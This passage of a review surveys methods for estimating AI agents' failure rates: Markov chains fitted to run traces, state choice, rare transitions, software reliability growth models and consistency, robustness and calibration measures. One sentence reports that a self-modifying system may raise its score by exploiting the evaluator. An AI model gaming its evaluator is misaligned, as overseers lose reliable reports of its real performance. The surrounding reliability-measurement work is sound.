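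TraceToChain then tests whether the agent's next state depends on more than its present one. It uses the Akaike information criterion to compare a first-order chain, which considers only the present state, with a second-order chain, which also considers the one before. This score rewards a model for predicting the recorded transitions and penalises it for each extra parameter. TraceToChain keeps the first-order chain only if it scores better.

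A Kolmogorov–Smirnov goodness-of-fit test checks the timing of success by measuring the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of steps to success in the recorded runs and in the fitted chain. TraceToChain accepts the chain if chance could explain the gap and the first-order model also does better in the other comparison. The timing test includes only successful runs, so a chain could pass it and still give the wrong proportion of successes.

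Le and colleagues ran both checks on simulated data with known answers. The procedure accepted all 30 sets of runs from first-order chains and rejected all 15 sets from a second-order chain. The timing test alone would have rejected none of the 15. But the simulated dependence on the previous state was strong, and the comparison covers only one extra step of memory, so it might miss a mistake at step 3 that causes trouble at step 30.

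Finally, TraceToChain puts intervals on its estimates in two ways. One starts from a Dirichlet distribution over the exits from each state, much as Pietrantuono and colleagues did for the shares of request types. The other is a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws whole runs from the data with replacement and re-estimates the chain each time. The intervals can be wide for uncommon states. In one set of runs, the estimated chance of going directly to success was 6.4% from the tool-calling state (interval 3.9% to 9.4%) and 5.7% from the waiting state (interval 0.7% to 15.3%).

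### The held-out test

The main validation used seven sets of 400 runs, named after agent frameworks such as ReAct and AutoGPT. Le and colleagues fitted a chain to 200 runs from each set and used it to predict the share of the other 200 that would have succeeded by each step, up to step 50. The largest gap between prediction and observation in any set was 5.3 percentage points, and the median of the seven sets' largest gaps was 4.8 points. All seven chains passed the timing test.

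Le and colleagues generated every run in this test from an absorbing Markov chain, then added noise to the descriptions of the steps. The structure of the chains imitated MAST, a public collection of failures in multi-agent systems, but no agent produced the runs. The results show, as the researchers acknowledge, that TraceToChain can recover a Markov chain when there is one to recover, but they don't show that real agents are Markovian.

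The 5.3-point gap is also roughly what sampling alone would produce. If about half of runs succeed, two random samples of 200 from the same source will typically differ by around five percentage points. An assessor who ignored the steps and used the observed success curve from the first 200 runs would probably have done about as well. Le and colleagues treat the observed curve as the baseline and say the chain's advantage lies in questions that the curve can't answer. The test included no question of that kind, such as predicting success at a step limit longer than any in the data.

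The same paper derives the Goel–Okumoto reliability growth model as a limiting case of a one-state chain and shows how pass@k and pass^k change when repeated runs share hidden conditions. Both results hold whether or not real agents satisfy the first-order assumption, but applying them to an agent requires evidence about how that agent behaves.

### How much history matters

An agent may not be Markovian, because the context the model receives at each step usually contains its earlier outputs and the results of its tool calls. For example, two runs may both be in the "act" state, but the one with the right order number in its context is more likely to succeed than the one with the wrong number.

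If the state included the entire context, the process would be close to Markovian as long as nothing outside the context changed. But almost every state would occur only once, so the assessor would have almost no repeated states to count. Koohestani, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Are Agents Probabilistic Automata?*, accordingly tie the choice of a formal model for an agent to the limits on its memory and to how much detail the assessor removes from the record.

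Hidden differences between runs can make a prediction wrong even when the chain reproduces the observed success rate exactly. After the improvement to "act", half of the 31.0% of runs that used to fail there get another chance, which is 15.5% of all runs. The chain assigns them the same success rate as fresh runs, 65.3%, which accounts for the whole predicted gain of 10.1 percentage points. If these runs had failed because their tasks were hard, perhaps only 20% would go on to succeed. The gain would then be 3.1 points, and the improved agent would succeed 58.3% of the time.

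In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) built simple state models for twelve public datasets covering coding, web browsing, desktop use and customer service. Most of the datasets contain agents' runs, but one is synthetic and another consists of demonstrations. The state in each model is the last recorded activity, such as a search or a message from the user, and the models needed only 7 to 43 states.

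Cho and colleagues measured how well a model predicts the next activity in bits, where fewer bits mean less uncertainty. These are the results for 2,000 runs of SWE-agent, which tries to fix problems in software projects:

| Information used | Uncertainty about the next activity |
|---|---|
| None (all activities equally likely) | 4.585 bits |
| Overall frequency of each activity | 2.850 bits |
| Last activity | 1.071 bits |
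| Last activity and a longer history | 0.686 bits |

Most of the improvement comes from knowing the last activity, which supports the idea that a simple chain captures much of what agents do. But knowing the earlier activities as well reduces the remaining uncertainty by about a third, from the equivalent of 2.1 equally likely choices to 1.6. Earlier activities would make no difference in a first-order chain, so the agent's behaviour is not first-order Markovian with these states.

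The extra history seems to matter less for predicting failure. Cho and colleagues trained classifiers on features of each run, such as how often it visited each state and how unusual its transitions were. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing scores 0.5, while the classifiers scored 0.799 on SWE-agent and 0.941 on a customer-service test for a telecom company. When they based the measures of unusual behaviour on two previous activities instead of one, the average score fell by 0.021.

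This is good evidence that the steps contain information about the outcome. The classifier's AUROC was already 0.722 halfway through SWE-agent runs, compared with 0.784 at the end under the same cross-validation. The result is much weaker evidence about failure rates, because AUROC depends only on the ranking of runs and would stay the same if every run's estimated risk doubled. Cho and colleagues also tried a simple monitor that flags runs likely to fail. On SWE-agent, its F1 score, which combines missed failures and false alarms, was 0.904. Flagging every run would have scored 0.914, since 84.3% of the runs failed.

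### Choosing the states

The states in such a model depend on what the assessor chooses to record. For SWE-agent, Cho and colleagues sorted commands into categories such as searching, editing and executing, so an edit that fixes a bug and an edit that introduces one lead to the same state. This omits the difference most likely to affect the outcome, though the categories may be adequate for predicting the next command.

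Agents can also share a set of states and have very different failure rates. For each part of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, Cho and colleagues built a single model from runs by four language models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and it could reproduce the activity sequences of all four. They conclude that the tools and tasks shape the structure more than the language model does. But the transition probabilities differed, and calculating a failure rate from an absorbing chain requires those probabilities. Classifiers trained on one language model's airline runs scored 0.926 on average for that model and 0.773 for the others.

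A developer can choose the states by hand. In *ProbGuard*, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025) use conditions specific to each application to turn runs into states, then learn a Markov chain to warn of unsafe behaviour before it happens. They tested this on household robots and self-driving vehicles. They also calculate how far the learned probabilities could be from the true ones because the sample is finite, but this bound can't correct a choice of states that hides something important.

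*TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) automates the choice with a decision tree. The tree splits the agent's recorded conditions by questions such as "has it written any files?", choosing the questions that best predict which tool the agent will use next. This method needs no record of success or failure, but it can put two conditions with the same likely next tool in one state even if one of them is far more dangerous.

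TriCEGAR produces a Markov decision process, which is like a Markov chain but leaves some choices open, in this case which tool the agent uses. The program can calculate the highest probability of success and the lowest probability of failure over all ways of choosing tools. Both are best cases, so neither estimates how often the agent actually fails. But if even the lowest probability of failure is too high, a developer has good reason to worry.

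The evidence for TriCEGAR is still thin. TriCEGAR reports a test on 1,000 ordinary runs and 1,000 runs with deliberate anomalies, using randomised file operations. The method detected runs of unusual length and runs with an unusual balance of reading and writing, but it raised many false alarms about the balance. The paper attributes the false alarms to states that were too broad. The planned remedy, which was not yet built, is to split a state when the model implies behaviour that the logs don't support.

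*ATLAS* (2026) instead uses a language model to guide the grouping before an algorithm learns the transitions. Groups that make sense to a reader are easier to inspect, but they don't necessarily separate high-risk conditions from low-risk ones. When Cho and colleagues used known outcomes to group activities, the average AUROC for predicting failure rose by 0.044 across eight datasets. This suggests that an assessor estimating failures should use outcomes to choose the states and set aside other runs to check the result.

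### Rare transitions

Failures in a reliable agent are rare, so the transitions that matter most have the least data. If an agent fails in 3 of 1,000 runs, the assessor has only three transitions to failure from which to estimate the probability of failing from each state, even if the runs contain 13,000 recorded steps.

Even seeing every transition once can take a while. Whittaker and Thomason's menu program needed 40 tests in one simulation and 26 in another before every transition in the usage chain had occurred. Cho and colleagues derive a sufficient number of runs for seeing all r transitions with probability 1 − δ, if each appears in a run with probability at least p and the runs are independent:

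ln(r/δ) / p

For SWE-agent's 51 transitions, with p at 1% and a 95% chance of seeing them all, this gives about 693 runs. If the rarest transition appears in only one run in 1,000, the number rises to about 6,930. Estimating that transition's probability with any precision would take many more runs.

The researchers also treat missing or scarce data differently. TriCEGAR assigns unobserved transitions a probability of zero. This makes sense for detecting unusual behaviour but is dangerous for estimating a failure rate, because an agent that hasn't failed yet would appear incapable of failing. Cho and colleagues remove most transitions that occurred only once, which simplifies the model but could delete the only recorded path to a serious failure.

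TraceToChain's smoothing errs in the other direction. In a chain with five transient states, a state with 100 recorded exits and no failures gets an estimated failure chance of 1/107, or 0.9%. With ten exits, the estimate is 1/17, or 5.9%. Smoothing in effect adds one imaginary failure to each state, five in all. If the agent fails once in 1,000 runs, an assessor with 200 runs should expect 0.2 real failures, so the estimated failure rate would come almost entirely from the smoothing. Le and colleagues' tests don't reveal this problem because failures were common in their simulated runs.

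### Richer models

When TraceToChain rejects a chain, Le and colleagues recommend dividing the runs into more uniform groups, describing the steps differently or using a richer model. The simplest way to enrich the model is to add history to the states. For example, "act after one error" and "act after three errors" could become separate states, which might help if repeated errors are a sign of trouble.

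A longer memory leaves fewer observations for each state. A second-order chain built from five states has up to 25 pairs of states, and one built from 43 states has up to 1,849. Cho and colleagues show how much this can hurt predictions with RPNI, an older algorithm that produced between 382 and 59,510 states on their datasets. Its predictions of the next activity had an average uncertainty of 3.40 bits, worse than the 2.44 bits achieved by ignoring the order of activities. Their best results came from combining the last activity with a regression on recent history, which uses a longer memory without giving every possible history its own state.

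A semi-Markov model lets the time spent in each state follow any distribution, which is useful when some tool calls return at once and others hang for minutes. *Software Reliability Model for Modular Program Structure* (Littlewood, 1979) applies one to conventional programs, with failures possible both inside modules and in the transfers between them. For an agent, such a model could improve estimates of failures per hour, but it would not by itself account for the effect of an earlier mistake, such as misreading an order ten steps ago.

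A hidden Markov model is better suited to that case. In this model, each run has a hidden condition, such as "on the right track" or "working from a wrong order number", that affects both the visible steps and the chance of failure. The assessor can't observe this condition directly, but infers the probable condition from the sequence of steps. However, the assessor must decide how many hidden conditions there are, and several different models may fit the same runs about equally well.

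An assessor could test any of these models more rigorously than Le and colleagues did by fitting it to real runs stopped after 20 steps, predicting the success rate at 40, and checking the prediction against a fresh set of runs that continue to 40. An assessor could also predict the effect of a repair before anyone tests the repaired agent. Le and colleagues have not yet applied even their original split to runs from SWE-bench, a test of software repair, or from τ-bench, because they first need stable descriptions of the individual steps.

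## The case for and against reliability growth models

The methods described so far estimate the failure rate of an agent that stays the same, but developers usually change their agents often. They read the failed runs, reword the instructions, restrict a tool or switch to a newer model, and then want to know how much the agent has improved and how much more testing it needs.

Engineers use reliability growth models to estimate the failure rates of conventional software. They estimate from past failures how the failure intensity, the expected number of failures per unit of exposure, falls as programmers repair faults. If the unit of exposure is a run, a low failure intensity approximately equals the probability that a run fails.

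### Four models of repair

Jelinski and Moranda (1972) assumed that a program starts with a fixed but unknown number of faults, N, and that each adds the same amount, φ, to the failure intensity. Every failure leads to an immediate repair, which removes one fault and adds none. After i repairs, the intensity is

φ(N − i)

With 50 faults and φ at 0.002 per run, the intensity starts at 0.1 and falls to 0.014 after 43 repairs. Each repair lowers the intensity by the same amount, which is unrealistic. Sommerville (2008) explains in *Reliability growth models* that testers tend to find the most common faults early, so early repairs help more than later ones.

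Goel and Okumoto (1979) used a nonhomogeneous Poisson process, in which the intensity can change over time and the numbers of failures in separate periods are independent. The expected number of failures by time t is

m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt))

Here a is the expected number of faults that testing would eventually find, and b is the rate at which testing finds each remaining fault. The intensity is b times the expected number of faults left, or ab·e^(−bt). Yim notes in *Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models* (2025) that this model also assumes faults are repaired immediately without introducing new ones.

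Suppose a is 50 and b is 0.002 per run. After 1,000 runs, e^(−2) is 0.135, so the model predicts 43 failures, with about 6.8 faults remaining and an intensity of 0.0135 per run. If the developers stopped fixing faults at that point, the chance that the next 100 runs all succeed would be about 26%. Reducing the intensity to 0.001 would take about 2,300 runs in total. The main attraction of growth models is that a team can use them to forecast how much testing is left.

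Musa and Okumoto (1984) set no limit on the number of failures. In their model,

m(t) = (1/θ) · ln(1 + λ₀θt)

where λ₀ is the initial intensity and θ determines how quickly it falls. Each repair helps less than the one before. With λ₀ at 0.1 and θ at 0.0346, this model starts at the same intensity as the Goel–Okumoto example and also predicts 43 failures in the first 1,000 runs. After that, the two forecasts separate:

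| Runs | Failures, Goel–Okumoto | Intensity, Goel–Okumoto | Failures, Musa–Okumoto | Intensity, Musa–Okumoto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 43 | 0.0135 | 43 | 0.0224 |
| 2,000 | 49 | 0.0018 | 60 | 0.0126 |
| 5,000 | 50 | 0.000005 | 84 | 0.0055 |

At 5,000 runs, one model predicts a failure every 220,000 runs and the other predicts one every 183. The first 1,000 runs would hardly help a tester choose between them, because the models predict 32 and 29 failures by run 500, a difference well within chance variation.

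Littlewood and Verrall (1973) treated the effect of a repair as random. In their model, the failure intensity stays constant between failures. After repair i, the model draws a new intensity from a gamma distribution with shape α and mean α/ψ(i). If ψ rises with each repair, the intensity tends to fall, but any single repair can raise it. For example, if α is 2, a repair that increases ψ by half lowers the average intensity by a third but has a 35% chance of making the program fail more often.

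| Model | Number of faults | Effect of a repair | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jelinski–Moranda | Fixed but unknown | Always removes one fault, with equal benefit | Same as in real use |
| Goel–Okumoto | Finite on average | Always removes one fault | Constant detection rate per fault |
| Musa–Okumoto | No limit on failures | Always helps, but less each time | Stable mix of demands, with time measured by execution |
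| Littlewood–Verrall | No count needed | Random, sometimes harmful | Constant intensity between failures |

None of the four can turn test results into a failure rate for customers unless the tests follow the operational profile.

### A frozen agent shows no growth

If an agent fails 5% of runs and nobody changes it, it will fail about 50 times in every 1,000 runs, so the cumulative count of failures follows a straight line. The Goel–Okumoto curve can match that line only if a is enormous and b is tiny, and the estimate of a then does not indicate how many faults the agent has.

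Chance can also make a constant failure rate look like reliability growth. Suppose an agent with a constant failure rate of 5% has 30 failures in its first 500 runs and 20 in the next 500. Given 50 failures in all, about one test in ten would show a fall at least this large by chance. A Goel–Okumoto curve fitted to these counts has a = 90 and b = 0.0008, which implies that the current failure intensity is 3.2% and falling, with only 40 failures still to come. But the agent will continue to fail 5% of runs indefinitely. A tester should therefore check whether a constant rate explains the data before fitting any growth model.

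Neither conventional programs nor agents improve without repairs. Testers of a conventional program can keep a list of distinct faults, and new entries become rarer as testing goes on. Such a list may be hard to keep for an agent, because two failures on the same request may have different causes, and the request may succeed the next time without any repair.

### An update can change every failure probability

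A typical repair to a conventional program edits a few lines and leaves its behaviour on most demands unchanged, whereas replacing an agent's language model can alter the failure probability of every demand at once.

Suppose an agent fails on 2% of returns and 8% of exchanges, and a test contains equal numbers of each. Its failure rate in the test is 5%. After a model update, it fails on 6% of returns and 1% of exchanges, so its test failure rate falls to 3.5%. The update made exchanges much less likely to fail and returns three times as likely to fail, rather than removing one fault from a list.

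Such a change can also make a forecast wrong. In the earlier example, the Goel–Okumoto model predicts about six failures between runs 1,000 and 2,000. If a new underlying model raises the agent's failure probability to 3% at run 1,000, the agent will fail about 30 times in that period. The earlier failures could not have shown this increase, because they occurred when the agent used a different underlying model.

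### Changes to an agent as repairs

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) defend growth modelling for AI systems in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*. They argue that engineers can keep the established methods if they reinterpret the terms. Repairs then include retraining, revised policies and tighter controls on what an agent may do, and exposure can be measured in miles, tool calls or hours spent on tasks. They mention prompt edits among the changes that require new tests, and an edit made in response to failures could reasonably count as a repair too.

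They propose to handle updates by including the version as a covariate, an explanatory variable in the model. A common form is

λ(t) = λ₀(t) · e^(βx)

where λ₀(t) is the baseline intensity and x is 1 for the new version and 0 for the old one. The intensity can then jump when the version changes. Covariates can also record changes to tools, memory and the documents an agent searches.

Pan and colleagues propose extending this to systems that modify themselves. They would treat each change the system keeps as a repair to a numbered version, and run independent tests before and after it. They warn that the system may score higher by exploiting the evaluator, in which case the growth curve would rise without any improvement for customers.

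This defence answers the objection about frozen agents, since growth models are meant only to describe systems under repair. It only partly answers the objection about updates, because a version covariate can describe a jump in the failure rate once the new version has produced some failures, but can't predict the next jump. In its simplest form, it also assumes that an update changes all failure probabilities by the same factor.

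In the example of returns and exchanges, the update multiplied the overall failure rate by 0.7. A shop where returns make up 90% of requests might apply that factor to its old rate of 2.6% and expect 1.8%, but its actual rate after the update would be 5.5%. Estimating a separate coefficient for each kind of request would avoid this mistake, but it requires data on each kind from the new version.

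The unit of exposure can mislead as well. If a prompt edit doubles the number of tool calls per run and leaves the failure rate per run unchanged, a growth curve based on tool calls will show a large improvement.

### Does a prompt edit remove a fault?

For the customer who could make only one change to her order, a developer might add an instruction to compare the savings before filing anything. That could reduce the failure probability on her request from 30% to 5%, but it might also make the agent ask needless questions in simple cases or run out of steps in long ones. It is hard to identify a specific fault that the edit removed.

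Repairs to an agent are harder to check than repairs to a deterministic program, where the tester can rerun the failed input once. If an agent fails on a request 30% of the time, one successful rerun is weak evidence that a repair worked, because the agent would succeed 70% of the time without it. The tester would need nine successes in a row to bring the probability of getting that result without a repair below 5%. For a request that fails 5% of the time, the tester would need 59.

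Tightening an agent's permissions is the change most like a conventional repair. If the software around the agent blocks exchanges that the customer hasn't confirmed, the agent can't file one, whatever the model produces. Some runs that would have ended in an unconfirmed exchange may now end in a refusal or a loop, so the tester still has to count failures of every kind. Retraining is least like a conventional repair because it can affect how the agent handles every demand.

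### Which models tolerate harmful repairs?

The Jelinski–Moranda and basic Goel–Okumoto models don't allow for repairs that fail or add faults. Goel and Okumoto also proposed a version with imperfect repair, in which the intensity after i attempted repairs is

φ(N − pi)

Yim describes p as the probability of imperfect debugging, but the formula makes sense only if p is the probability that a repair succeeds, since setting p to 1 gives the Jelinski–Moranda model. With 50 faults, φ at 0.002 and p at 0.8, the failure intensity after 43 repair attempts is 0.031, more than twice the value under perfect repair. This version allows for failed repairs, but its failure intensity still never rises.

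The Musa–Okumoto model sets no limit on the total number of failures, which suits a system that keeps acquiring faults, but its failure intensity also can only decrease. Littlewood and Verrall's model handles harmful repairs best, and its random steps allow a large jump in the failure rate after an update. If ψ stays constant, the model can represent a series of changes that bring no improvement on average.

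That flexibility requires estimating how much repairs vary, which takes many repairs. Seven versions of an agent provide only six changes to learn from. The changes also have to be similar enough to share a trend. For example, rewording an instruction gives a developer little evidence about the likely effect of a new language model.

Repairs that add faults have long been a problem for ordinary software, and they are the main reason the National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) concludes that growth models have "at best, limited use" for predicting the reliability of software in development. Yim raises the related objection that when companies update a service daily or weekly, developers keep adding and removing faults, so there is no fixed total to estimate.

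Suppose we extend the Goel–Okumoto example so that updates add one new fault every 100 runs, while testing still finds each fault at a rate of 0.002 per run. The number of faults settles at five, where testers find them as fast as developers add them. The failure intensity then settles at 0.01 per run however long testing continues, whereas the original model would predict that it falls towards zero.

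### Old evidence after an update

Pan and colleagues say that evidence about an AI system expires when its model, tools or source documents change. They advise developers to document every change and retest the parts it affects. This advice is sensible but hard to reconcile with growth modelling, which uses results from old versions to estimate a trend and could not do so if every change made those results worthless.

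The two ideas can be combined by using old runs only to inform the expected trend and basing the claim about the current version mainly on that version's own runs. Zhao notes that traditional software reliability has methods for carrying evidence between versions. A simple approach is to give old runs less weight.

Suppose an old version failed in 50 of 1,000 runs, and the new one has failed in 4 of 200. The new runs alone give an estimate of 2%, with a 95% interval from about 0.5% to 5%. If each old run counts for a tenth of a new one, the combined estimate is 9 failures in 300, or 3%. If old runs count fully, it is 4.5%. The estimate depends heavily on the weight, which the assessor has to justify from knowledge of what changed. A high weight might be reasonable after a correction to one tool's error message, but any weight much above zero would be hard to defend after a change of language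 model.

### The same formula inside a single run

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* claims to recover the Goel–Okumoto model as a limit of the absorbing chain used by TraceToChain. The derivation starts with a chain that has one working state. At each step, the agent succeeds with probability μ, fails with probability ε or continues. The chance of having succeeded within d steps is

R(d) = μ/(μ + ε) · [1 − (1 − μ − ε)^d]

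The paper then takes the limit in which both probabilities approach zero, ε becomes negligible compared with μ, and the number of steps grows in proportion to 1/μ. The fraction at the front approaches 1, and the rest approaches 1 − e^(−μd), which has the form of the Goel–Okumoto curve with a equal to 1. When μ is 1% and ε is 0.01%, the exact chance of success within 100 steps is 63.1%, and the limiting formula gives 63.2%. The paper's simulations also approach the curve under six settings.

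The mathematics is correct, but the curve measures something else:

| | Goel–Okumoto model | Limit of the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal axis | Testing time, such as runs | Steps within one run |
| Vertical axis | Failures found so far | Chance that the run has succeeded |
| Meaning of b | Detection rate of each fault | Chance of success at each step |
| Why the curve flattens | Programmers have repaired most faults | Most runs have already finished |

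The Goel–Okumoto model and the chain share a formula because each describes an event that happens at a constant rate, and the time until such an event follows an exponential distribution. The event is the discovery of a fault in the Goel–Okumoto model and the success of a run in the chain. Adding up the discovery curves of 50 faults gives the Goel–Okumoto curve for the whole program. Nothing in the chain finds or repairs a fault, and the limit applies only when almost every run eventually succeeds.

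An agent that doesn't change between runs could follow this curve closely within every run while its failures accumulated at a constant rate across runs. The paper says the limit explains when growth estimators are meaningful for agents' runs. Where the limit holds, it justifies using the exponential curve for the time to success, but it gives no reason to expect the agent to improve over a series of tests.

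### Growth models on AI failure data

*Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (Zheng, Clark and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 application of reliability growth models by Faddi and colleagues. Faddi's group trained an image classifier on 50,000 pictures until it reached a set accuracy, such as 70%. They then repeatedly tested it on a mixture of clean pictures and pictures altered to cause mistakes, retraining it on that mixture after each round. The models predicted the cumulative number of misclassified pictures from covariates such as the learning rate, the strength of the alterations and the mix of attack methods.

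Zheng and colleagues fitted the models to 90% of the data and predicted the remaining 10%. They show the two best fits as curves but give no prediction error. The test is also short. If the experiment has 30 rounds, as in their example, the last 10% is only three rounds, and a cumulative count rarely changes direction that quickly.

The experiment treats retraining as a repair, as Pan and colleagues recommend. Accuracy first fell under attack and then recovered, so there were real changes to model with the covariates. But the growth models assume that even unlimited testing would produce a finite number of failures, which is false for a classifier that keeps making mistakes on a small share of new pictures.

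California requires companies testing self-driving cars on public roads to report the miles driven and any disengagements, in which a car leaves autonomous mode. Min and colleagues (2022) fitted several growth models, including Musa–Okumoto, to reports from December 2017 to November 2019. According to Zheng and colleagues, the results suggested that Waymo's and Cruise's cars were improving.

Pan and colleagues reanalysed the same 479 disengagements with a simpler model, which estimates a constant monthly percentage change in disengagements per mile for each company. The intervals here follow from their standard errors:

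| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Monthly change | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1% | −5.1% to +1.0% |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% | −9.1% to −4.7% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% | −20.4% to −6.2% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8% | −3.6% to +5.5% |

The evidence for reliability growth is good for Cruise and Pony AI, but Waymo's improvement could be chance. Min and colleagues, who modelled individual cars and allowed the trend to curve, got a different result. The variance of the monthly counts was about twice the Poisson value for Waymo and three times for Pony AI, so Pan and colleagues widened the standard errors, which made Waymo's trend look less convincing.

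These data show how well a trend fits the past, and neither account reports prediction error for later months. Disengagements are also an imperfect measure of failure. Safety drivers may take over less often as they become more trusting, and the count excludes dangerous behaviour that no one interrupts.

Yim studied seven years of outages in machine-learning services with billions of users. Outages became much less common after about 40 months, though the monthly count still rose and fell. Yim tried 56 standard distributions on three relatively stable years and concluded that models with one parameter are too simple. This doesn't rule out the Goel–Okumoto model, which has two parameters and which Yim did not fit. The monthly test was also weak, since a uniform distribution passed it easily. Yim's stronger argument is that the services are continually updated. Experiments were a cause of 18.6%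 of recent outages and migrations were a cause of 9.0%, and both involve deliberate changes to a service.

Yim then compared ways of forecasting the next month's outages. Over six years, TimesFM, a large pretrained forecasting model, did best, with a mean absolute error of about 18% of an average month's outages. A six-month moving average had an error only 1.3% larger. In the last two years, when outages varied less, a moving average did better than TimesFM. A growth model for such a service should at least beat a moving average, which needs no theory of faults or repairs.

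### The missing agent logs

A limited search of preprints found no growth model fitted to the failure logs of language-model agents. Pan and colleagues likewise say that the field lacks long-term records linking agents' failures to exposure, versions and repairs. Collections of reported incidents can't replace such records because they don't show how many runs succeeded.

A company could use its own records to test how well a reliability growth model predicts an agent's failure rate. It would need to log every run with the agent's version, the kind of request, the outcome and the developers' changes since the previous version. It could then fit the model to the earlier versions and predict the next version's failure rate before release. The prediction would be useful only if it was regularly closer to the actual rate than the previous version's failure rate, which the company could use as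 an estimate without fitting a model.

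## The case that one failure rate is not enough

The binomial method, Markov chains and growth models all estimate one number, the probability that a run fails. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this number leaves out much of what a user needs to know. They imagine two file-management agents that each complete 80% of their tasks. One fails by putting documents in the wrong folder, while the other sometimes deletes them permanently, so users would not treat the two as interchangeable.

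In *New Paper*, a summary for general readers, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish accuracy, which concerns the rate of failures, from reliability, which concerns their nature. They take four dimensions of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields: consistency (whether a system behaves the same way each time), robustness (whether it keeps working when conditions change), predictability (whether it can tell when it is likely to fail) and safety (whether it limits the harm when it does fail). Musa and Zhao use "reliability" more narrowly, to mean the probability of operating without failure, so part of the disagreement is only about terminology.

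### Two agents that fail one run in ten

Suppose a steady agent always fails on the same tenth of its tasks and always succeeds on the rest, while an erratic agent has a 10% chance of failing on every task. Like the earlier pair of agents that failed 5% of runs, they look the same in a test with one run per task, but repeated runs can tell them apart:

| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
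| Failure rate per run | 10% | 10% |
| All five runs at one task succeed (pass^5) | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| At least one of five runs at one task succeeds (pass@5) | 0.90 | 0.99999 |
| One run at each of five randomly chosen tasks, all succeed | 0.59 | 0.59 |

The agents differ only when someone repeats a task. A company whose agent prepares the same report every week would notice the gap in pass^5, but in a shop where each customer brings one new request, either agent would fail on a tenth of the requests.

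If the tasks that the steady agent fails have something visible in common, such as payment by gift card, the shop can send those to a person and trust the agent with the rest. Its developers can reproduce a failure with one run and check a fix with one more. But retrying doesn't help, and if the failed tasks look like all the others, the agent will fail the same customers every time and nobody will know in advance who they are.

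Retries greatly help the erratic agent. If a program can recognise a bad result, one retry cuts the failure rate to 1% and a second cuts it to 0.1%. Without such a check, taking the majority result of three runs would still cut it to about 2.8%. These figures assume that attempts are independent and that a failed attempt does no damage. In the shop, an agent that has filed the wrong exchange has used up the customer's only change, so a retry comes too late. Repairs are also hard to confirm, because the agent may succeed on a rerun even if the fault remains.

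Rabanser and colleagues prefer the steady agent because it allows targeted debugging and suitable safeguards. This makes sense for customer service, where mistakes are hard to undo, provided someone can find the tasks it fails. A programmer with good automated tests would be better off with the erratic agent.

### Twelve measures

Rabanser and colleagues divide the four dimensions into twelve measures, each scored from 0 to 1:

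| Dimension | Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | (2p̂ − 1)², averaged over tasks, where p̂ is the success rate on a task |
| | Types of action | Similarity between runs in how often each type of action occurs |
| | Order of actions | Similarity between runs in the sequence of actions |
| | Resources | Falls as cost, time and number of calls vary more between runs |
| Robustness | Tool faults | Success rate with faults divided by normal success rate, capped at 1 |
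| | Environment | The same ratio with renamed fields and changed data formats |
| | Prompt | The same ratio with reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and success rate |
| | Discrimination | AUROC: the chance that a successful run has higher stated confidence than a failed one |
| | Brier | 1 minus the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome |
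| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
| | Harm severity | 1 minus the average severity of violations, among tasks that had any |

Outcome consistency is a rescaled measure of the variance in an agent's results across runs of the same task. An agent that succeeds in all five runs of a task scores 1, and so does an agent that fails all five. Four successes score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Given enough runs, the steady agent would score 1 and the erratic agent 0.64.

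Calibration and discrimination are easy to confuse. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help users decide which results to check.

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier measure. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of it because an average could hide rare disasters.

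### Accuracy rose faster than reliability

The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. The first was GAIA, with 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The second was the airline part of τ-bench, limited to 26 of its 50 tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24. Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. Further runs used reworded instructions, altered formats and faulty tools. Agents also rated their own confidence after each task.

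Accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks over these two years, while overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Outcome consistency was low throughout. It ranged from 30% to 75% in an earlier version with 14 models, but this range is only a rough guide because the researchers later corrected the formula given in an earlier preprint. Agents tended to choose the same types of action in every run but in a different order. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones.

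Results on the other dimensions were mixed. Most models handled tool faults and changed formats well, but several did much worse on GAIA when the question was reworded. Calibration improved, especially in Claude models, but most agents remained overconfident on τ-bench. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but stagnated or fell on GAIA. Recent models broke fewer rules. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

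The gap between accuracy and reliability is hard to interpret because outcome consistency depends on accuracy. An agent with the same success rate on every task has a consistency score of 0.64 if that rate is 10%, zero if it is 50% and 0.96 if it is 99%. A weak agent can therefore become less consistent as it improves to middling accuracy. Some models in the study were more consistent on GAIA's hardest tasks, which Rabanser and colleagues attribute to consistent failure. So a flat trend in consistency may partly reflect models passing through the middle of the accuracy range.

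The good scores for handling tool faults also warrant some caution. The experiment triggered a fault in 20% of tool calls, but in the published procedure the testing software tries to recover up to three times, with success chances of 30%, 50% and 70%, before the agent sees anything. If the software ran as printed, agents saw a fault in only 2.1% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3).

### Breaking the tools on purpose

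In this kind of test, called fault injection, engineers deliberately cause a failure and watch how the system responds. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) combines fault injection with changes to the wording of tasks. Its 20 tasks cover scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping, and a program checks the final state of the records. Gupta tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, both now old models, in two agent designs, with two runs per condition.

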